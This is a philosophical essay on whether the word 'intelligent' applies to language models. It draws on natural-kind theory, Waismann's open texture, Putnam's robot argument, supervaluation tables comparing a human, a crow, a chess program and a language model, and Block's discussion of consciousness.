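Serpico (2018), in *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, asks whether human intelligence is a natural kind. He tries out the philosopher Richard Boyd's theory that members of a kind tend to share a cluster of properties because some mechanism produces them together. No single property is essential, so a tiger with three legs and no stripes is still a tiger. For intelligence, the properties would include success at verbal, logical and mathematical tests, and the mechanism would be g, the general factor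 of intelligence. Serpico thinks this improves on treating intelligence as a simple quantity like height, because two people can have the same low IQ for different reasons, such as a head injury and poor schooling.

But g may be only a statistical pattern and not a mechanism, in which case the abilities we call intelligence are only a list. Serpico concludes that we needn't treat intelligence as a kind, and that specific processes may be better candidates for kinds. He compares the search for genes for general intelligence to a search for genes for escaping predators quickly. An animal's speed is real and measurable, but the genes affect particular traits that contribute to it.

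Serpico argues only about g and the research based on it, so intelligence might still have some other sort of nature. Brigandt, in *How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about 'natural kinds'*, observes that every recent theory of natural kinds fits some of the kinds scientists use but not others. A concept that fails Boyd's test might therefore pass another theory's test. But nobody has yet found a mechanism that clever people, crows and octopuses share and that stones and calculators lack, so we can't check a language model for it.

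Even if scientists found such a mechanism, it might not settle how to use the word "intelligent". In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that the stones Europeans called jade were two different minerals, now known as jadeite and nephrite. Jewellers went on calling both jade, though they could have kept the word for only one without contradicting his findings. If human brains and language models turned out to solve problems by unrelated mechanisms, people might likewise call both intelligent, or keep the word for the mechanism they knew first.

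Speakers also have to want the word to follow the science. In 1818 New York required inspectors to examine fish oil and charge a fee, and a merchant named Samuel Judd refused to pay it on whale oil. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified that whales were not fish, but the jury decided against Judd. The jurors may have been wrong about whales, or they may have used "fish" as traders did, for anything people caught at sea, in which case Mitchill's anatomical evidence was irrelevant.

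### When past use fits several properties

Science can also reveal that a word never picked out one thing. Isaac Newton and his followers used "mass" without knowing about relativity, in which there are two quantities they might have meant. Rest mass is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass grows with speed:

m = m<sub>0</sub> / √(1 − v<sup>2</sup>/c<sup>2</sup>)

Here m<sub>0</sub> is the rest mass, v is the speed of the body and c is the speed of light. A body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms at 60% of the speed of light. At the Earth's orbital speed, the two masses differ by only about five parts in a billion, so Newton had no reason to distinguish them.

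The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that nothing about Newton's use of the word "mass" determined whether he meant relativistic mass or rest mass. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field concluded that the word "partially" referred to each. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true only of relativistic mass, and "A body's mass is the same for every observer" is true only of rest mass. On Field's account, neither sentence, as Newton would have meant it, is simply true or simply false. A claim that combines them is false, because neither quantity makes both sentences true. Many other sentences, such as "It takes more force to speed up a body with more mass", are true of both quantities.

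"Intelligent" may be in the same position as "mass". In healthy adults, solving new problems, learning from experience, pursuing goals and being alive all occur together, much as rest mass and relativistic mass are nearly equal at low speeds, so nobody had to say which of them the word meant. A language model has some of these properties without the others, just as the two masses differ in a very fast particle. The comparison is imperfect because physicists can define both masses exactly, and nobody can define the abilities nearly so well.

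Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that it is usually clear what a scientific term refers to, even though nothing seems to decide which assumptions belong to its definition. If a single thing fits every assumption, the term refers to that thing whichever of them are part of the definition. This explains why people could talk about human intelligence for centuries without agreeing on a definition. The argument is less reassuring about language models, because they fit some of our assumptions about intelligent things and not others.

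In his 1945 paper "Verifiability", the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that users of almost any word for things in the world could meet a case for which they have no rule. He imagined an animal that looked and behaved like a cat but later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, and asked whether it would be a cat or a new species. He called this feature of words open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people already hesitate over some shades. People use "cat" without trouble in practice, but they can't list in advance every situation that would make them hesitate.

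Waismann's argument shows that a definition written for today's language models would probably leave gaps for later systems, such as one whose weights changed with every conversation. It doesn't show that today's language models fall into a gap. Open texture means only that we could meet a case where we would hesitate to apply a word, and we recognize most new cats as cats without hesitation. To show that our past use of "intelligent" doesn't settle whether the word applies to language models, one has to find properties that fit that use equally well but give different answers for language models.

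### Putnam's robots

When a concept gives no answer for a new case, speakers can choose one. Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, argued that we would have to choose whether to call a robot conscious. He used "conscious" broadly, to cover thoughts and character traits as well as feelings.

Putnam imagines a robot called Oscar who has the same psychology as a human being. He means that the simplest good explanation of Oscar's behaviour uses the same psychological states and laws as the explanation of ours, although Oscar has electronic switches where we have nerve cells. One reason he considers for denying that Oscar is conscious is that a robot only replays what its programmer put in, as a gramophone plays a record, so when we laugh at its joke we are admiring the programmer's wit. He answers that a robot that learned the way a child does could produce jokes its programmer never thought of. He adds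 that we could discover that we are artefacts and that our makers foresaw every word we say, but it would be strange to conclude from this that we had never been conscious.

Putnam finds the arguments on the other side no better, and he also rejects the view that Oscar either is or isn't conscious and we can never know which. Against this view, he imagines that robots like Oscar build their own machines, called ROBOTS. A robot philosopher knows exactly how ROBOTS work, physically and psychologically, but still wonders whether they are "conscious". We would think the philosopher had no further fact to find, and Putnam says we are in the same position with Oscar. He concludes that the question "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". Until we decide whether to treat robots as members of our linguistic community, "Robots are conscious" is neither true nor false. He would prefer to include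 them, because excluding them for having hard parts seems to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

The case of the ROBOTS is weaker for feelings than for intelligence. Someone who believes that pain is a further fact that no description of a mechanism captures will say that the robot philosopher may be missing something too. Few people believe this about intelligence. If we knew everything a system could do and how it did it, the only remaining question about whether it was intelligent would seem to be how to use the word.

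Putnam also infers that there is no correct answer from the failure of every argument he examines, but somebody might find a better one. Oscar is a much more favourable case than a language model. Putnam's complaint about discrimination applies to people who reject Oscar only because of what he is made of. Someone who won't call a language model intelligent because it forgets everything between conversations is citing a psychological difference, so the complaint doesn't apply to them.

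Rogers Albritton, who commented on the paper, thought Putnam was too ready "to give robots the vote". He doubted that we would be deciding anything, since we might just find ourselves treating a talkative robot as one of us. This reasonably describes what has happened with chatbots. Millions of people ask them for advice and argue with them, though no community decided that they should.

Deciding how to use a word also has consequences we don't control. The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) uses the example of C3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, whose reports are normally accurate. We are free to use "means what it says" only for things with feelings. But if we then treated C3PO's words as noise, we would suffer badly, because his warnings would be just as accurate as before. Similarly, agreeing to call a language model unintelligent won't make its proofs any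 less correct.

### Testing four systems with supervaluation

Even if past use leaves a word open, some claims that contain it are still true. Supervaluation, a method that Bas van Fraassen developed in the 1960s and Kit Fine applied to vague words in 1975, helps to identify them. No exact height separates tall men from the rest, for example, but we could draw a line at 180, 183 or 185 centimetres. Each line is a sharpening of the word "tall", meaning that it makes the word precise and leaves the clear cases as they were. A line at 150 centimetres isn't admissible, because it would count short men as tall.

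A claim is settled as true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, settled as false if it is false on every one, and otherwise unsettled. If the three lines are the only admissible ones, a man of 190 centimetres is tall, a man of 170 is not, and whether a man of 182 is tall is unsettled. But "If he is tall, so is his taller brother" is settled as true, because wherever the line is drawn, if he counts as tall, his brother does too. "Either he is tall or he isn't" is also settled as true. However, anyone who equates being true with being settled as true has to give up the principle that it is true that p exactly when p.

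To apply this to "intelligent", we need properties that its clear cases share. The table lists six and shows how they apply to an adult human, a crow, an ordinary chess program and a leading language model. We consider the language model within a single conversation, without saved notes, because the answers would be different for a product with a memory.

| Criterion | Human | Crow | Chess program | Language model |
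|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves problems it hasn't met before | Yes | Yes | Yes, in chess | Yes |
| Does so in several unlike kinds of task | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Handles abstract subjects such as algebra | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Keeps what it learns from experience | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Has needs or goals of its own | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Is alive | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Some of these entries are open to argument. A critic may doubt that a language model solves really new problems, though this is harder to maintain now that models have found proofs mathematicians had sought for decades. Every sharpening considered here requires the first two properties, so a system has to solve new problems in more than one kind of task, but the sharpenings differ in what else they require.

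| Sharpening | Further requirement | Human | Crow | Chess program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving | None | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Abstraction | Abstract subjects | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Learning | Keeping what it learns | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Agency | Needs or goals of its own | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Life | Being alive | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Result | | Settled: yes | Unsettled | Settled: no | Unsettled |

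"The human is intelligent" is settled as true, and "The chess program is intelligent" is settled as false. The claims about the crow and the language model are both unsettled, but each is true on a different set of sharpenings. Finding out whether language models have goals of their own would not settle the claim about them, because Problem-solving and Life would still give different answers.

On Abstraction the language model is intelligent and the crow isn't, and on every other sharpening the crow is. So "At least one of them is intelligent" is true on every sharpening and is settled as true, although neither "The crow is intelligent" nor "The language model is intelligent" is. Critics of supervaluation consider results like this a defect, because if one of the two is intelligent, it seems there should be an answer to which one. Supporters reply that there isn't always an answer when a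 word has several good meanings.

The share of sharpenings a language model passes, say two out of five, also doesn't measure how intelligent it is, because that share depends on how we divide the sharpenings. If we split Life into one version that requires a living body and another that requires a living brain, the model would pass two out of six, although nothing about it had changed.

### Who chooses the sharpenings

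The language model counts as intelligent if Problem-solving and Abstraction are the only admissible sharpenings, and as not intelligent if Learning and Life are the only ones. Defenders and critics of language models will therefore disagree about which sharpenings are admissible, and this looks like the dispute they started with. They can't use the table to decide who is right, but they can use it to identify which requirement they disagree about, and some requirements are easier to defend than others.

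Henry Molaison, the patient known as H.M., is a difficult case for Learning. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy, and afterward he formed almost no new conscious memories. Two years later he scored an above-average 112 on an intelligence test. If intelligence required keeping what one learns, we would have to doubt that he was still intelligent, but hardly anyone who met him doubted it. A defender of Learning could reply that he still improved at new manual skills with practice, but it is odd to suppose that his intelligence depended on that. The defender could instead require only that a system has learned at some point in the past. Molaison meets this requirement, and so does a language model, since training changed its weights.

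Abstraction has a similar problem because it excludes young children. The two-and-a-half-year-olds in the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues knew no algebra, but they followed demonstrations and worked out where a reward was hidden. If we drop Abstraction for excluding them, the crow passes every remaining sharpening, and "The crow is intelligent" becomes settled.

Every ordinary human is alive, so we can't point to one who isn't to rule out life as a requirement for intelligence. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) defends a similar requirement, arguing that we can literally attribute psychological states only to living creatures, and that a creature's biological nature affects the psychological significance of what it does. Putnam's paper discusses a related argument by the philosopher Paul Ziff. If something in the garden grows like a flower but turns out to contain wheels and tiny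 furnaces, we call it a clever mechanism and not an unusual plant. So we judge whether a thing is alive by its structure, and Ziff inferred that a mechanical robot could be neither alive nor conscious, however it behaved.

Putnam replied that structure matters so much for plants because they don't do much, and that the organisation of behaviour counts for more in something that acts like an animal. He also imagined two robots with the same psychology, one built of soft material like living tissue and the other of metal. Ziff's rule might make the soft one alive and conscious and the metal one a mere machine, and Putnam thought many English speakers would find this arbitrary. His reply is stronger for intelligence than for life. Ziff had at least shown that we look inside a thing to see whether it is alive. When we call a crow's solution intelligent, we may look into how the crow found it,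 but we don't check whether its cells divide.

The argument over language models therefore comes down to whether intelligence requires life or goals of one's own. People who insist on either need a reason beyond the fact that all the familiar examples have it, because those examples also all breathe oxygen, and that doesn't make oxygen a requirement for intelligence. No such reason has persuaded most researchers, but someone might still find one, for example by showing that a system without needs of its own has no standard by which its solutions could be better or worse for it.

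### Why consciousness is a different case

Philosophers have had a very similar argument about consciousness. In "The Harder Problem of Consciousness" (2002), Ned Block discusses Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. He supposes that Data is just like us in every way that ordinary psychology describes, but has a brain that works on quite different physical principles. When a human is in pain, a state with a certain role (injury causes it, and it causes groaning and a wish for it to stop) always occurs together with a certain kind of biological activity, so no experiment on humans can show which of them matters for pain. Block thinks we don't even know what would count as evidence about whether Data is conscious.

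Papineau went further in *Thinking about Consciousness*, published the same year. He argued that our concepts of conscious states are too vague to determine whether they refer to the role or to the physical state that plays it. There may then be no fact about whether a being like Data feels pain, however much we learn about him.

As with intelligence, people fixed the concept of pain by human cases, in which several properties occur together, and in the new case those properties separate. But Papineau's conclusion is much harder to believe about pain. If Data touches a hot stove, it seems that either it hurts or it doesn't, whatever we decide to say. Block takes this intuition seriously, so he thinks we may be ignorant of a real fact. We have no comparable intuition that a language model must be either intelligent or not, because its intelligence doesn't seem any way to it unless it is also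 conscious. So if the question of whether the model is intelligent has no answer, we can accept this without supposing that we have overlooked anything inside the model.

The candidate properties also differ between pain and intelligence. For pain, they are a role and the biological state that plays it, which always occur together in humans. For intelligence, few philosophers consider biological material a serious candidate, and Block himself called it chauvinism to deny that Martians with very different minds could be intelligent. The main candidates are abilities, and a person can have some of them without others, as Molaison did. Researchers can therefore learn something about the concept of intelligence from unusual people, but such cases can't help with Block's problem about Data.

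Mistakes about pain and intelligence also have different consequences. If we wrongly decide that a machine feels no pain, we may be cruel to it, and a convenient choice of words would not excuse us. The main danger of using "intelligent" badly is that we expect the wrong things of the machine.

### What to do with the word

One way to judge a use of "intelligent" is therefore by whether it leads people to expect the right things. Calling GPT-6 Astra intelligent without qualification encourages listeners to reason about it as they would about a person. Because it is strong at mathematics, they may then expect too much of it in simple games. Calling it unintelligent is just as risky, because listeners might conclude that it can only repeat what it has read and be unprepared when it finds a new proof or a weakness in their company's software.

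In *Intelligent Behaviour* (2022), the philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo suggests how scientists could keep the word "intelligence" and make it more useful. He characterises intelligence by what a system does, such as behaving flexibly across different situations, and leaves the mechanisms for research to discover. Psychologists, biologists and AI researchers could then agree on what they were trying to explain before they agreed on the explanation. He thinks the popular idea that intelligent systems work by manipulating internal representations of their surroundings needs refining. On an account like this, a language model's behaviour could be intelligent in some respects even if its mechanism turned out to be nothing like ours.

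Coelho Mollo's proposal does not require finding a hidden nature first. But Block's machine, which looks up every reply, poses a problem for it, because the machine would behave as flexibly as its programmers could arrange. Anyone who bases an account of intelligence on behaviour must either count that machine as intelligent or also consider how it works. The problem is small in practice, since nobody could build such a machine.

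Speakers can also add a qualification. "Intelligent at mathematics" is useful because a listener then knows which tasks to expect success in. If he hears "strangely intelligent", in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense, he learns not to rely on his experience of people, but not where the surprises will be. Qualifications can also become less useful over time. In *Turing cycles*, P. D. Magnus points out that "AI" came to cover all machine learning, partly through marketing, and that people then needed "artificial general intelligence" to mean something more. That phrase now makes readers think of C3PO or Commander Data, so it suggests much more than general ability.

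Magnus himself thinks of human-level intelligence as "a tangle of related things", and says that the answer to whether AI has it may be yes in one sense and no in another. This favours replacing the question of whether a model is intelligent with questions about separate abilities, such as whether it can prove theorems it hasn't seen, learn the rules of a game without instructions, or remember next week what a user told it today. These questions have answers, and a "no" to one doesn't cast doubt on a "yes" to another. Such answers are the most useful for someone deciding whether to trust a model with a particular job.

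Splitting intelligence into separate abilities may also hide a common cause. If abilities rise and fall together across models, as several studies found, that cause would help to predict the next result. Words for the separate abilities, such as "remembers" and "reasons", also come from human cases, so they raise the same difficulty as "intelligent" on a smaller scale. The test of repeating digits showed this for memory. We still have to settle what we mean by remembering a telephone number, though that is usually easier than settling what we mean by intelligence.

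Bender would rather drop the word and name each system by what it does. This keeps people from concluding that a system understands them because it writes well. But the replacement names also shape expectations. Someone who knows Astra only as a text generator has no reason to expect much from it in mathematics. Serpico's doubts about whether intelligence is a kind don't imply that we should stop talking about it either. He quotes the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues, who compare general intelligence to health. There are no genes for health in general, and it has no location in the body. Doctors can still truthfully say that one patient is healthier than another, though they also examine the heart and lungs separately before they operate.

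How precise a word needs to be depends on what people are using it for. The New York jury had to decide whether whale oil counted as fish oil, and zoology could not help them determine what the lawmakers had intended. The legislature soon amended the law to exclude whale oil, and the inspectors could do their work without an agreed definition of a fish.
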